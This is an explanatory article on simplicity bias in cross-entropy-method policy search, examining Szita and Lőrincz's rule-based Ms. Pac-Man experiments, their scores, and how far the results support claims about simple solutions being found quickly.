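# Simplicity bias in stochastic policy search: why simple solutions may be found quickly when they exist

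## What are policy search and simplicity bias?

Policy search is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards instead of worked examples. A policy search tries out whole policies, or ways of behaving, and uses how well they do to choose what to try next. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a search or learning method to return simple solutions more often than equally good complex ones. In *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies*, Szita and Lőrincz (2007) argued that their policy search did well on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man because it had a rich set of policies to draw on and was biased towards the simple ones.

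A policy is a rule or function that determines what an agent does, given what it observes. The agent could be a robot, a thermostat, or a program playing a game. A thermostat's policy can be a single rule, such as turning the heating on below 19 degrees, while a policy for a video game may need dozens of rules or a neural network. A policy's score measures how well the agent did under it, such as the points at the end of a game. If the environment involves chance, the same policy can get different scores on different runs, so a searcher usually averages a few of them. Szita and Lőrincz, for example, averaged three games per policy.

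A method that learns a value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation onward, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Policy search compares only the scores of complete policies, without making these estimates, so it does not need to work out which decisions raised or lowered the score.

However, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and four possible actions in each, there are 4²⁰ policies, or about a trillion. artint.info's *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms*, part of an online textbook, contrasts this growth with methods that learn what to do in each state separately, whose time and memory can grow linearly or polynomially with the number of states. A policy search that works on a large problem must therefore leave most policies untried, so it matters which ones it tries.

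### From guessing to the cross-entropy method

The most basic policy search is guess-and-check, which draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution until one passes the test. It learns nothing from failed candidates, so its speed depends only on the solution density, the probability that one random draw passes. If the density is one in a thousand, the search takes a thousand draws on average.

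Szita and Lőrincz point out that random guessing finds the best candidate policy if the number of draws is unlimited. They also cite a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready to the effect that no method does better on the most general class of problems. Practical problems are less general, and uniform guessing can be impractically slow on them. The number of draws needed depends on the distribution the policies are drawn from. A handful is enough if the distribution is sharply peaked around a good policy, but it may take far more if the peak is elsewhere. Finding a good distribution is at least as hard as finding a good policy, so one cannot simply start with it.

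The cross-entropy method (CEM) approaches a good distribution in stages. Reuven Rubinstein first devised the underlying algorithm in 1997 to estimate the probabilities of rare events in networks, and he soon turned it into an optimiser by treating "this candidate has a very high score" as the rare event. The standard account is by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*. Each round of the loop runs as follows:

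1. Draw N candidates from the current distribution.
2. Score them and rank them.
3. Keep the best fraction ρ (rho). These ρN candidates are the elite samples.
4. Refit: within a chosen family of distributions, find the member closest to the elite samples.
5. Smooth: move the old parameters a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards the fitted ones, and go back to step 1.

The search stops when the score needed to enter the elite has not risen for several rounds, or when nearly all of the distribution's weight is on one candidate. ρ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

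CEM selects its elite using only the ranking of the scores, so replacing every score by its cube leaves the elite unchanged. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) treats this invariance as a design principle. It discusses CEM as one of the estimation-of-distribution algorithms, a wide family of optimisers that maintain a probability distribution over candidates and repeatedly update it.

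A toy problem from de Boer and colleagues shows the gain over guessing. The task is to recover a hidden string of ten bits, and a candidate's score is the number of bits that match. In each round they drew 50 candidates and refitted the sampling distribution to the best five, without smoothing. The lowest score among the best five was 7 in the first round, 9 in the second and 10, a perfect match, in the third, after 150 candidates in all. Guess-and-check needs 1,024 draws on average to find the same string, and it would succeed within 150 about 14% of the time.

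This toy problem is easy for CEM because every correct bit raises the score. If only a perfect match earned a point, all candidates would tie until one happened to match, the elite would be an arbitrary five out of 50, and CEM would have no advantage over guessing. CEM therefore depends on finding partly successful candidates that resemble fully successful ones.

### Why fitting comes down to counting

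"Closest" in step 4 has a precise meaning. Let u be the distribution that gives equal weight to every elite sample, and let g be a member of the family from which the method draws. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (also known as the cross-entropy distance, hence the method's name) from u to g is

D(u‖g) = Σ u(x) ln u(x) − Σ u(x) ln g(x),

where the sums run over the elite samples. The first sum does not depend on g. To make the divergence small one has to make the second sum large, and the second sum is the average log-probability that g gives to the elite samples. The closest distribution is thus the maximum-likelihood fit, the one under which the elite samples would have been least surprising.

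Suppose each candidate is a row of on/off variables, each drawn independently with its own probability p of being on. A variable that is on in k of the n elite samples contributes k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. Setting the derivative, k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), to zero gives p = k/n, the fraction of elite samples in which the variable is on. For a choice among several options, the method likewise sets each option's probability to its frequency among the elite samples. For continuous variables drawn from a bell curve, it uses the mean and standard deviation of the elite samples, as described in *CEoptim* (2015), a paper on a software package for the method. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) applies the method to control and also refits a bell curve to an elite set, for example the best 10 of 100.

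(The divergence is not symmetric, and the pseudo-code of Szita and Lőrincz prints its two arguments the other way round. Taken literally, that version would be infinite for any g that gives some weight to a candidate outside the elite. The update they go on to use is the count, which belongs to the order given here.)

Their rule-based policies give a concrete case. Such a policy has a fixed number of rule slots, places that may each hold one rule or stay empty. A slot starts with probability 0.5 of being filled, N is 1,000 and ρ is 0.05, so there are 50 elite samples. Suppose 35 of them fill the slot. The fitted value is 35/50 = 0.7. With α = 0.6 the new probability is

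0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62,

and in the next round about 620 of the 1,000 policies will fill that slot, up from about 500. The probability rose because the filled slot was commoner among the elite than among candidates in general. Had 25 of the 50 filled it, nothing would have changed. Luck plays a part too: for a slot with no effect on the score, the count varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and each chance excess or shortfall moves the probability a little.

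Smoothing keeps a single round of samples from fixing a slot permanently. Without it, a slot that happened to be empty in all 50 elite samples would drop to probability 0, and no later policy could fill it. Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat, who applied CEM to policy search in 2003, warn in *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search* that such early zeros and ones can trap the search in a mediocre solution. With smoothing at α = 0.6, the probability falls only to 0.2. But ten such rounds in a row reduce it to about 0.00005, which practically rules the slot out, since only about one policy in 19,000 would then fill it.

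### What "simple" can mean

A policy may be simple because it has few rules or because few of its rules affect what the agent does. Its nominal length is the number of rules written in it, and its effective length is the number that affect the agent's behavior. Suppose a program goes down a list of rules and executes the first one whose condition holds. If the top rule is "flee when a ghost is within four cells", a lower rule "flee when a ghost is within three cells" never runs. A list of these two rules has a nominal length of two and an effective length of one.

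Then there is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a policy in a given language. Picking one rule from a stock of 42 takes about 5.4 bits. The language makes a great difference here. "Flee the nearest ghost" is a single symbol where a programmer has already supplied that behaviour, and a substantial piece of code where the only vocabulary is map coordinates and compass directions. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is the best-known attempt at a measure that depends less on the choice of language.)

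These measures can differ for the same policy. A policy made of the same rule copied a hundred times has a large nominal length, but an effective length of one and a very short description. A policy with a single rule whose condition contains fifty arbitrary thresholds has the minimum length in rules but takes many bits to describe.

Szita and Lőrincz use "low complexity" in several senses. Their abstract refers to a compact description, but in their discussion a low-complexity policy may contain very many rules, of which only a few usually apply concurrently. *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, published a year earlier in 2006, required instead that only a few rules be applied in the game. A policy that uses twenty rules over a game, two at any moment, meets the later definition but arguably fails the earlier one. The appendix to the 2006 paper gives another definition, based on relatively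 few decisions whose conditions and effects have compact descriptions. Evidence that a search favours simplicity in one of these senses is not necessarily evidence that it does so in the others.

### Where a bias can sit

Part of the simplicity bias may come from the representation, the format in which policies are expressed, because it determines which policies are possible and which are short. A list with 30 slots cannot hold 31 rules, and if the list can include unused rules, many policies that look long will behave simply. In the appendix to their 2006 paper, Szita and Lőrincz go further and impose a hard limit on complexity by allowing only policies with few rules, built from a modest number of conditions and actions.

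The starting distribution can have a bias of its own. In one of the Ms. Pac-Man experiments, a policy has 30 slots and there is a stock of 42 rules. If each slot is filled with probability 1/2, and a filled slot is equally likely to hold any of the 42 rules, then a particular policy with L rules has probability (1/2)³⁰ × (1/42)ᴸ. Each additional rule makes a particular policy 42 times less likely, so a given three-rule policy is about 200 billion times as likely as a given ten-rule policy. But long policies are so much more numerous that the average draw contains 15 rules, and only about four draws in a million contain three or fewer. Whether this start favours simple policies therefore depends on whether one compares individual policies or lengths. The starting distribution is also a free choice. De Boer and colleagues call the initial setting "fairly arbitrary" for optimisation, and lowering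 the filling probability from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the average to three rules.

The update's counting formula does not by itself favor empty slots, since it works the same way if the labels "filled" and "empty" are swapped. Any bias towards short policies in the update must come from the scores, for instance because surplus rules interfere with useful ones, or from something the designer adds. Szita and Lőrincz added a small decay of the slot probabilities in every round. They attribute the bias to the representation and the learning method together, without estimating how much each contributes.

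The definition of simplicity bias concerns policies that are "equally good". If short policies score higher on a task, their scores are enough to explain why a search returns them. To detect a bias, one has to compare simple and complex policies that have the same score.

### Finding it fast and having it last

A preference for simplicity could help in two different ways. It could shorten the search, so that fewer candidates have to be scored before a good one is found. It could also improve generalisation, which means that the policy still works in situations that weren't used to score it.

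How quickly a search finds a policy does not determine whether the policy will work on new problems. In a search for a way out of a maze, "turn right at every junction" is a short policy. If it leads out of the training maze, a search that favours short policies will find it early, but in the next maze it may lead in circles. A longer policy that keeps track of the passages already visited takes more time to find but works in both mazes.

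The claim about Ms. Pac-Man concerns how quickly the search finds simple policies. Szita and Lőrincz trained and tested only on the first level. The ghosts move partly at random, so the test games differed from the training games, but the maze was the same. Szita and Lőrincz appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that the simpler of two adequate explanations is preferable, when they call complex policies less likely, but their experiments do not test whether the simple policies would work in a new maze.

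### "If they exist"

The claim, as worded in 2007, is that "solutions with a compact description can be found quickly if they exist". Whether they exist depends on the task, not on the search. When a task has only long solutions, a search with a strong bias towards simplicity wastes draws on short policies that cannot solve it.

Szita and Lőrincz acknowledge this drawback. They write that more complex solutions are harder for CEM to discover and require special measures, such as added noise, to stop the distribution from settling too early. In 2006 they had excluded tasks whose good solutions are all complex from the scope of their framework, remarking that people find such tasks hard too. They give weaker support for their claim that many real-life problems have low-complexity solutions, citing a 1997 essay by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber but offering no count of such problems.

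The convergence theorem cited for CEM describes where the search ends up under mild conditions. It doesn't limit how many policies the search must score along the way, so it doesn't show that the search is quick. Even a fast success wouldn't show that simplicity bias was responsible. If good policies of every length are common in a task, a search with no preference for short ones will also find one quickly. To credit the bias, one would have to show that a search without it does worse on the same task with the same number of scored policies.

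## What did the Ms. Pac-Man experiments find?

In the 2007 experiments, the policies that CEM assembled from hand-written rules averaged 8,186 points on the first level of the game. Five non-experts who had played similar games averaged 8,064, and a complete policy that Szita and Lőrincz wrote by hand averaged 7,547. The best learned policy had only six rules. However, none of the experiments compared searches with and without a bias towards simple policies.

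### The game

The experiments used a clone of Pac-Man based on an open-source program. The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze with 174 dots, worth 10 points each, while four ghosts chase her. She starts with three lives and loses one whenever a ghost catches her. Four power dots, in the corners of the maze, are worth 40 points each and turn the ghosts blue for 15 seconds. Blue ghosts slow down and run away, and Ms. Pac-Man can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession. The next power dot sets the sequence back to 200. The most a player can score on the first level is therefore

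174 × 10 + 4 × 40 + 4 × (200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600) = 13,900,

plus 100 points for each fruit that appears and gets eaten. Ghosts account for 12,000 of the 13,900. A player who cleared the whole maze without eating a single ghost would score 1,900.

In the original Pac-Man, the ghosts follow deterministic routes, so players can memorise a winning sequence of moves. In the Ms. Pac-Man clone, each ghost heads straight for Ms. Pac-Man 80% of the time and moves at random the other 20%, but it cannot turn back. No fixed sequence of moves works in every game, so a good policy has to respond to what it observes.

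### How a policy chooses a move

Szita and Lőrincz estimated in 2006 that the game has about 10⁷⁰ states. Their agent sees a much smaller summary, which in the 2007 version consists of ten numbers. Four are path lengths, to the nearest dot, power dot, ghost and edible ghost. Two are straight-line distances, to the centre of the ghosts and to the centre of the uneaten dots. The agent also has a measure of how densely the ghosts crowd around Ms. Pac-Man, the length of the shortest route that visits all four of them, and a constant 1, which allows a rule to apply at all times. The tenth number is the safety of the safest nearby junction, which depends on whether Ms. Pac-Man or a ghost is closer to it. (The published formula subtracts the ghost's distance from Ms. Pac-Man's, which would give safe junctions negative values. The rules make sense only if one subtracts the other way round.)

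The agent acts through action modules, ready-made behaviours that a rule can switch on or off. Of the ten modules in the published list, five steer towards the nearest dot, power dot or edible ghost, away from the nearest power dot, or straight on. The other five are overlapping ways of staying safe. For example, one moves away from the nearest ghost without accounting for the other three, while another moves away from the centre of all four, which keeps Ms. Pac-Man from being surrounded but can run her into one of them. Szita and Lőrincz chose modules that were easy to program and did not try to find an optimal set. An eleventh module, which heads for the centre of the dots, is missing from their list but appears in their rules.

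A rule has the form "if this condition holds, switch that module on (or off)". The condition can compare an observation with a threshold, check whether a module is on, or combine several tests. A policy is a decision list in which each rule has a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. Whenever Ms. Pac-Man enters a new cell of the maze, about every 0.2 seconds, the program goes down the list and executes the first rule whose condition holds.

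A module gets the priority of the rule that switched it on. It stays on until a rule switches it off or switches on another module of the same priority, so several modules can be on at once. The one with the highest priority sets the direction, and those below it break ties. For example, if two corridors lead equally far from the nearest ghost, a lower-priority module that steers towards power dots can break the tie. When the modules don't determine a direction, the program picks one at random.

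### Two stocks of rules

In one experiment, CEM filled 30 slots from a list of 42 hand-written rules, of which 38 were different and four were exact repeats. The list included all eight rules of the hand-coded policy that Szita and Lőrincz compared with the learned ones. CEM could therefore have rebuilt that policy exactly, and it could improve on it only by selecting and ordering the hand-written rules better.

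The other experiment used random rules, with 100 slots that each had their own stock of 100 rules. Each rule had two random conditions and switched a random module on or off. The threshold in each condition came from a set of five values for that observation, which Szita and Lőrincz obtained by recording 100 games and dividing the observed values into equally common ranges. For the distance to the nearest ghost, the values were 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12. Many random rules are useless, and the large number of slots was meant to compensate for this. The rules still used the same observations and modules, so the experiment removed human knowledge about how to combine behaviours but kept the behaviours themselves.

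For each slot, CEM learns the probability of filling it and the probability of each rule it could hold. That makes 30 + 30 × 42 = 1,290 probabilities for the hand-written rules and 10,100 for the random ones. A training run had 50 rounds of 1,000 policies, and each policy played three games, so a run used 50,000 policies and 150,000 games. By the end, nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1, so Szita and Lőrincz could read off a single policy. They did ten runs per experiment and tested each resulting policy on 50 more games, or 500 games per experiment.

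They also ran a second optimiser, which they called stochastic gradient. Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues (2017) call it a simple stochastic hill climber in their survey of research on the game, *Pac-Man Conquers Academia*. Their name is better because the method computes no gradient. It starts with a random policy of six rules. At each step it makes 100 mutated copies, replacing each condition and each action with a probability of 5%, and continues from the copy with the best score. After 500 steps it has tried 50,000 policies, as many as CEM.

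### The scores

The table gives the 2007 results with concurrent actions allowed. Szita and Lőrincz reported quartiles instead of variances because the scores are far from normally distributed. The last column shows the range between the quartiles.

| Player | Average score | Middle half of games |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, hand-written rules | 8,186 | 6,682–9,369 |
| CEM, random rules | 6,382 | 6,147–6,451 |
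| Hill climber, hand-written rules | 5,449 | 4,843–6,090 |
| Hill climber, random rules | 4,135 | 3,356–5,233 |
| Random policy | 676 | 140–940 |
| Hand-coded policy | 7,547 | 6,190–9,045 |
| Five people | 8,064 | 5,700–10,665 |

Each random policy consisted of ten rules picked at random from the 42 and given random priorities. These policies averaged less than a tenth of the score CEM achieved with the same 42 rules, so having sensible rules is not enough and the selection matters a great deal. This row does not show how well guess-and-check would do, because guess-and-check would keep the best of 50,000 random policies, which could score far above the average.

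With CEM, hand-written rules scored about 1,800 points more than random ones. Replacing the hill climber with CEM raised the score by more, about 2,700 points with hand-written rules and 2,200 with random ones.

The learned policy's lead over the hand-coded policy is only 8%, and the middle halves of the two sets of scores overlap almost entirely. Its lead over the human players is 122 points. This comparison is also loose, because the people played the original clone and the agents played a re-implementation. According to Szita and Lőrincz in 2006, the re-implementation had no fruit, so only the people could score the extra hundreds of points from it. They report the same human average, 8,064, in both years. The results suggest that the learned policy plays about as well as casual players.

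The human players also lured the ghosts close together before eating a power dot, so that they could catch all four while the ghosts were blue. No learned policy did this. In 2006 Szita and Lőrincz attributed this to the agent's observations, which did not include how scattered the ghosts were. The 2007 version added the length of the route through all four ghosts, a rough measure of scatter, and one of the 42 rules steers away from power dots when that route is long. Szita and Lőrincz still saw no luring in any experiment. Luring may require a combination of rules that the search did not find, or one that these modules cannot express. The agent certainly could not learn some other human tactics, because it cannot observe how much of the blue period is left.

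Scores from the Atari 2600 version of Ms. Pac-Man are not comparable with those from one level of the clone, because games on the Atari version continue over many levels and mazes. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) reported 25,304 points on the Atari version, and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reported 243,401 for MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model of the game. Rohlfshagen and colleagues left individual papers' scores out of their review because differences between implementations make them misleading.

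### The best learned policy

The highest-scoring policy came from the hand-written rules and averaged 9,480 points over its 50 test games. In plain words, its rules are:

| Rule | Priority | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a ghost is less than 3 steps away | start fleeing the nearest ghost |
| 2 | 1 | the safest junction has a safety above 3 | stop fleeing |
| 3 | 2 | there is no edible ghost | start heading for the nearest power dot |
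| 4 | 2 | there is an edible ghost | start chasing the nearest one |
| 5 | 2 | ghost density is below 1.5 and a power dot is less than 5 steps away | start moving away from the power dot |
| 6 | 3 | always | start heading for the centre of the dots |

Most of the points come from eating ghosts, and most of the rules deal with ghosts. Ms. Pac-Man flees only when a ghost is very close. Otherwise she goes for a power dot and then for the blue ghosts. Rules 3 and 4 have the same priority, so switching on the chase replaces the module that heads for power dots. Without this, she might eat another power dot during the chase, which would reset the value of the next ghost to 200. Rule 5 keeps her from using up a power dot when few ghosts are near enough to catch. Rule 6 matters mainly late in the level, when only ordinary dots remain.

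Ignoring fruit, a player who collects everything except the fourth ghost after each power dot scores 7,500. To average 9,480, the policy must therefore have caught the fourth ghost, worth 1,600 points, more than once per game. This average probably slightly overstates the policy's performance, because the same games were used to choose it as the best of ten and to score it.

The six rules may not all have affected play. Szita and Lőrincz write that the program stops at the first rule whose condition holds. Taken literally, this means that rule 6 can never run, because there either is or isn't an edible ghost, so rule 3 or rule 4 always stops the program first. In the printed order, rule 5 could not run either, and the policy would have an effective length of four. Likewise, half of the hand-coded policy's eight rules would never run. But one of those rules tells Ms. Pac-Man to keep going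 in the same direction, and Szita and Lőrincz call it "surprisingly effective", so it must have run. Perhaps their program skipped any rule whose module was already in the required state, which would let it reach the lower rules, but they do not describe such a step. Without this detail, we can't tell how many of the rules in a learned policy affected play.

The best policy from the random rules had seven rules and averaged 7,199 points. Several of its conditions are always true, such as a test that a module is off when nothing in the policy ever switches it on. The search could leave a slot empty or change the rule in it, but it could not remove half a condition. The policy therefore has few rules, but its description length is longer than necessary.

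### How short the learned policies were

Szita and Lőrincz report average policy lengths only in the 2006 version. Policies learned from hand-written rules averaged 8.0 rules and those learned from random rules averaged 3.9, compared with nine rules in the hand-coded policy.

The search ended with much shorter policies than it started with. The first draws would have averaged 15 rules in the hand-written case and 45 in the random case. But the decay of the slot probabilities shortens policies whether or not short ones score better. This decay and the selection by score both contributed to the drop in length, and the published numbers don't separate their effects.

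The comparison with the hand-coded policy is also weak evidence. The two policies differ by only one rule, eight against nine, and the much shorter random-rule policies scored lower, 6,312 against 7,636. The random and hand-written rules also differ in size. A random rule in 2006 could have three conditions, while most of the hand-written rules published in 2007 have one.

The 2006 set-up differed in other ways. CEM drew 300 policies per round from the stock of 40 hand-written rules. For the random rules, it drew 1,000 per round and had 90 slots to fill. Both searches lasted 300 rounds, so they tried 90,000 and 300,000 policies respectively, compared with 50,000 in 2007. The 2007 searches still reached slightly higher scores.

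The largest change was in the hand-coded policy, which averaged 5,670 points in 2006 and 7,547 in 2007, after losing one of its nine rules. The lost rule may not fully explain the increase. The average for random policies also rose, from 257 to 676, which suggests that the game program or the modules had changed too. The advantage of learning over hand-coding shrank from 35% to 8%, so how much CEM seems to add depends heavily on the policy it is compared with.

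### No test of the simplicity bias

Szita and Lőrincz designed their 2007 experiments to test three assumptions: that the architecture works because of human domain knowledge, because of the optimiser, and because of concurrent actions. They replaced hand-written rules with random ones, CEM with the hill climber, and concurrent modules with a single active module. The last change lowered the average score in all four pairings of rules and optimiser. They did not list simplicity among these assumptions, but used it in the discussion to explain why a search through such a large space can succeed.

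Szita and Lőrincz remark, without giving figures, that a weaker decay of the slot probabilities left many surplus rules in the policies but did not affect performance. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the bias. If they are right, the explicit part of the bias removed surplus rules without improving the score, and any benefit to the score would have to come from another part of the method.

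The hill climber's policies were also short, so it is not an unbiased alternative to CEM. They began with six rules, and the mutations that Szita and Lőrincz describe never change that number. CEM could use up to 30 or 100 rules and still scored higher, so its lead is not evidence that a preference for short policies helps.

Noise in the scores is a more likely reason for CEM's lead. Half of the hand-coded policy's games fell outside the range from 6,190 to 9,045, so an average over three games is a rough measure of quality. The hill climber keeps only the top scorer among 100 copies, which may have been lucky, and discards the policy it came from. CEM refits its distribution to 50 elite samples and moves only part of the way toward the new fit, so a few lucky policies do less harm. Szita and Lőrincz similarly describe CEM as less fragile to occasional wrong changes.

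Szita and Lőrincz also chose the hill climber's settings by a coarse search, and they concede that a thorough one could narrow the gap with CEM. They add that evolutionary methods or simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end) could reach scores similar to CEM's. They think CEM's advantage is that it performs well with standard settings. They used standard values for its elite fraction and step size without trying others, but chose the number of random rules and slots by a coarse search.

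These experiments give little evidence that simple solutions are found quickly. Szita and Lőrincz report scores at the end of training, with no learning curves, so we can't tell whether CEM needed 5,000 policies or 45,000 to reach a good one. The size of the search space is a poor measure of the search's difficulty without the solution density. The 50,000 trials covered a minute fraction of the about 10⁴⁹ ways to fill 30 slots when each can be empty or hold one of 42 rules, but the solution density could still be high if many of those policies differ only in rules that never run.

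The coarse searches for good settings presumably used the same maze as the training and test games. A threshold such as "less than 3 steps away" may suit the corridors of this particular maze, and the 500 test games could not have revealed that dependence.

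## Why might a richer choice of actions make learning easier?

Szita and Lőrincz gave two reasons for the success of their search. The first was that a policy can run several action modules at once, which in their view makes the policy space rich enough to contain good policies. The second was the bias towards simple policies. They did test the first reason, by allowing only one module at a time.

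### How modules combine

The program executes at most one rule per cell of the maze, so several modules can be on together only because each stays on after the rule that started it has run. Suppose a rule with priority 3 switches on "head for the centre of the dots", and a rule with priority 2 then switches on "head for the nearest power dot". A few cells later a ghost comes close, and a rule with priority 1 switches on fleeing. All three modules are now on. Fleeing takes precedence, and the other two break ties. When a rule switches fleeing off, the other two are still on, so no rule needs to restart them.

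Persistence also gives a policy some memory. The hand-coded policy starts fleeing when a ghost is less than four steps away, and stops only when the ghost is more than seven steps away and a safe junction is near. If a ghost is five steps away, Ms. Pac-Man flees only if she was already fleeing. Two short rules are enough to produce this behavior, although neither has a condition about the past.

A newly switched-on module replaces the one of equal priority. Each of the three priorities therefore holds one of the ten listed modules or none, which allows at most 11³ = 1,331 arrangements, against 11 when only one module may act. (Leaving out arrangements in which one module occupies two priorities brings the count down to 1,021.)

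A good policy may need very few of these combinations. Matuz and Lőrincz (2011), in *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World*, rebuilt the system and found that their optimised policy, which averaged 6,680 points, used only six. In each, fleeing was either on or off, and Ms. Pac-Man was either heading for a power dot, moving away from one or chasing an edible ghost. A module that heads for the nearest dot was always on underneath. A rich space helps because it contains these six combinations, and the policy can leave the other thousand or so unused.

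Matuz and Lőrincz also saw a behaviour that nobody had programmed. One rule sends Ms. Pac-Man towards the nearest power dot when there is no edible ghost, and another sends her away from it when the dot is close and few ghosts are around. The two rules alternated, so she zigzagged next to the power dot, in effect waiting for the ghosts to arrive. Both rules have priority 2 and their modules replace each other, so this behaviour comes from switching quickly between modules and does not need concurrency.

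Some rules in the six-rule policy from 2007 could never run if the program always stopped at the first rule whose condition held. In explaining the zigzag, however, Matuz and Lőrincz write that when the rule for moving away from the power dot is already on, the program checks the rule for approaching it. If the 2007 program did the same, the policy's lower rules could run.

### One module at a time

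Szita and Lőrincz disabled concurrency by making the program switch off every other module whenever a rule switched one on. They then repeated all four training experiments.

| Optimiser and rules | Several modules | One module | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, hand-written rules | 8,186 | 5,631 | −31% |
| CEM, random rules | 6,382 | 5,417 | −15% |
| Hill climber, hand-written rules | 5,449 | 4,415 | −19% |
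| Hill climber, random rules | 4,135 | 2,267 | −45% |

The advantage of hand-written rules over random ones shrank from 1,804 points to 214 with CEM, but grew from 1,314 to 2,148 with the hill climber. The CEM result suggests that the hand-written rules were valuable mostly because their modules worked together, but the hill climber result does not fit that explanation.

The test is somewhat unfair to the single-module agent, because it had to use rules written for concurrent modules. "Always head for the centre of the dots" is a harmless low-priority tie-breaker when several modules can be on, but it may cancel an escape when only one can. With rules written for one module at a time, the loss might have been less than 31%. The random rules were not written with concurrency in mind, so the 15% loss with them is probably a fairer estimate for CEM.

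The best single-module policy had only two rules. Ms. Pac-Man heads for the nearest power dot when no ghost is edible, and chases an edible ghost when there is one. This policy averaged 6,041 points over 50 games. She collects the main source of points, but she never flees and eats ordinary dots only when they lie in her way.

Both rules also appear in the six-rule policy that averaged 9,480. They have the same priority, so their modules replace each other even when concurrency is allowed, and the two-rule policy would play the same way under either setting. CEM could therefore have returned the two-rule policy in the main experiment, but it found one three times as long that scored 3,439 points more. Simplicity alone cannot explain the success, because a search that stopped at the shortest workable policy would have scored only about 6,000 points.

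### The price of a larger vocabulary

Concurrency lets several modules act at once, but it does not add candidate policies. The number of ways to fill the rule slots is the same whether one module may act or several, and only the behavior of each policy changes. If useful rules no longer cancel each other, more of the policies may be good, which would raise the solution density. Szita and Lőrincz did not measure the density under either setting, so this is only a plausible explanation of their result.

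Adding rules or modules creates more candidate policies, but in the appendix to their 2006 paper, Szita and Lőrincz argued that modules are worth having because they give simple activities short descriptions, so the search can be restricted to short policies. They noted that the number of short policies grows only polynomially with the size of the vocabulary if the number of rules per policy is limited.

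Each rule in the six-rule policy is one of 42 possible rules with one of three priorities. That gives 126 options per rule, or about seven bits, so the policy takes about 42 bits, not counting the bits needed to state how many rules there are. There are about four trillion such policies, or 80 million for every policy that CEM tried in a run. The number is large even with polynomial growth, so the search still needs either many acceptable solutions or partial successes to guide it.

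Doubling the rule base to 84 rules adds one bit to each choice, or six bits for a six-rule policy, so a blind search for one particular policy of that size would take 64 times as long. The larger rule base could still shorten the search if one of the new rules replaced two old ones, since five choices of eight bits each take 40 bits, compared with 42 before the doubling. For policies of more than about eight rules, saving a single rule would no longer make up for the extra bits.

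Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out a similar trade-off for agents that choose actions step by step. They studied deterministic tasks in which only reaching the goal earns a reward, and asked what happens when the agent gains skills, such as a macro-action (a fixed sequence of basic actions). They measured two kinds of difficulty:

- Learning difficulty is the number of available actions times the average length of the shortest solution. It estimates the effort of learning from experience the agent already has.
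- Exploration difficulty is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that random actions reach the goal.

A task with four actions and a single 12-step solution has a learning difficulty of 4 × 12 = 48 and an exploration difficulty of 12 × log₂ 4 = 24 bits. Adding four skills that cut the solution to six steps leaves the learning difficulty at 8 × 6 = 48 but lowers the exploration difficulty to about 6 × log₂ 8 = 18 bits, so random actions succeed about 64 times as often. This happens because learning difficulty is proportional to the number of actions, while exploration difficulty grows only with the logarithm of that number. The example fits a general result of Li and colleagues that skills help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience.

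Li and colleagues checked the two measures on four tasks, including the 8-puzzle and a 2×2 Rubik's cube, each with 32 different sets of actions. Together, the measures correlated strongly with how much experience several learning algorithms needed. Skills helped less where solutions were less compressible, meaning they had fewer recurring patterns for a skill to capture. Li and colleagues also proved that, for each measure, adding macro-actions makes some tasks harder.

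The modules in Ms. Pac-Man are more flexible than macro-actions, which are the same sequence of moves everywhere. The module "flee the nearest ghost", for example, produces different moves in different situations. The theory suggests that such flexible skills are more likely to help, though its main theorems don't cover this game because the ghosts are random and the rewards are frequent.

More choice also lowered scores in some of the experiments by Matuz and Lőrincz. For each of their six combinations, they used CEM to optimise a new set of actions and priorities for the periods when that combination was active. Ms. Pac-Man scored more during those periods, but a behaviour that scores more while it is active can leave her in a worse position afterwards. Her average for the whole game rose in only two of the six cases, by at most 132 points, and fell in the other four, once to 1,770.

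### The designers' share

An obvious objection is that the good performance comes from the designers' knowledge. The modules already contain path-finding, several ways to avoid ghosts and the judgement that power dots matter. In 2006 Szita and Lőrincz themselves called this knowledge a key factor in the performance, and said they believed pre-wired knowledge was necessary for good results on many real problems.

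The experiments only partly separate the designers' contribution from that of the search. Random policies scored poorly, so the vocabulary is not enough by itself. But the hand-coded policy, which used the same modules and no learning, reached 92% of CEM's average, and every experiment kept the modules, including the one with random rules.

Szita and Lőrincz replied that supposedly knowledge-free experiments also contain a good deal of hidden knowledge. In a typical maze task, the program receives its exact position as a number and can "go north". A real robot sees only what is nearby, and has to combine readings from several sensors to work out where it is or to move exactly one unit in a given direction. They concluded that "go north" and "go towards the nearest power dot" are essentially on the same level, and that the role of human knowledge is to select observations and actions that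 suit the learning algorithm.

Every task does come with some vocabulary, but the reply is less convincing about how high-level that vocabulary can be. "Go north" is equally usable in good and bad plans in any maze, while "go towards the nearest power dot" includes a shortest-path calculation and a hint about what is worth doing. In the extreme case, designers could supply a module called "play the six-rule policy". The best solution would then be one rule long, and the search would find it at once, but only because the designers had already worked it out.

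The length of a solution therefore depends partly on how much of it the designers put into the modules. Compact solutions may still be found quickly if they exist, but in Ms. Pac-Man the designers helped to make them exist. Matuz and Lőrincz later called extracting useful features the main bottleneck of their architecture. Their example was ghost density, a single number that is very useful for deciding when to eat a power dot. They did not know a general way to make a program discover it.

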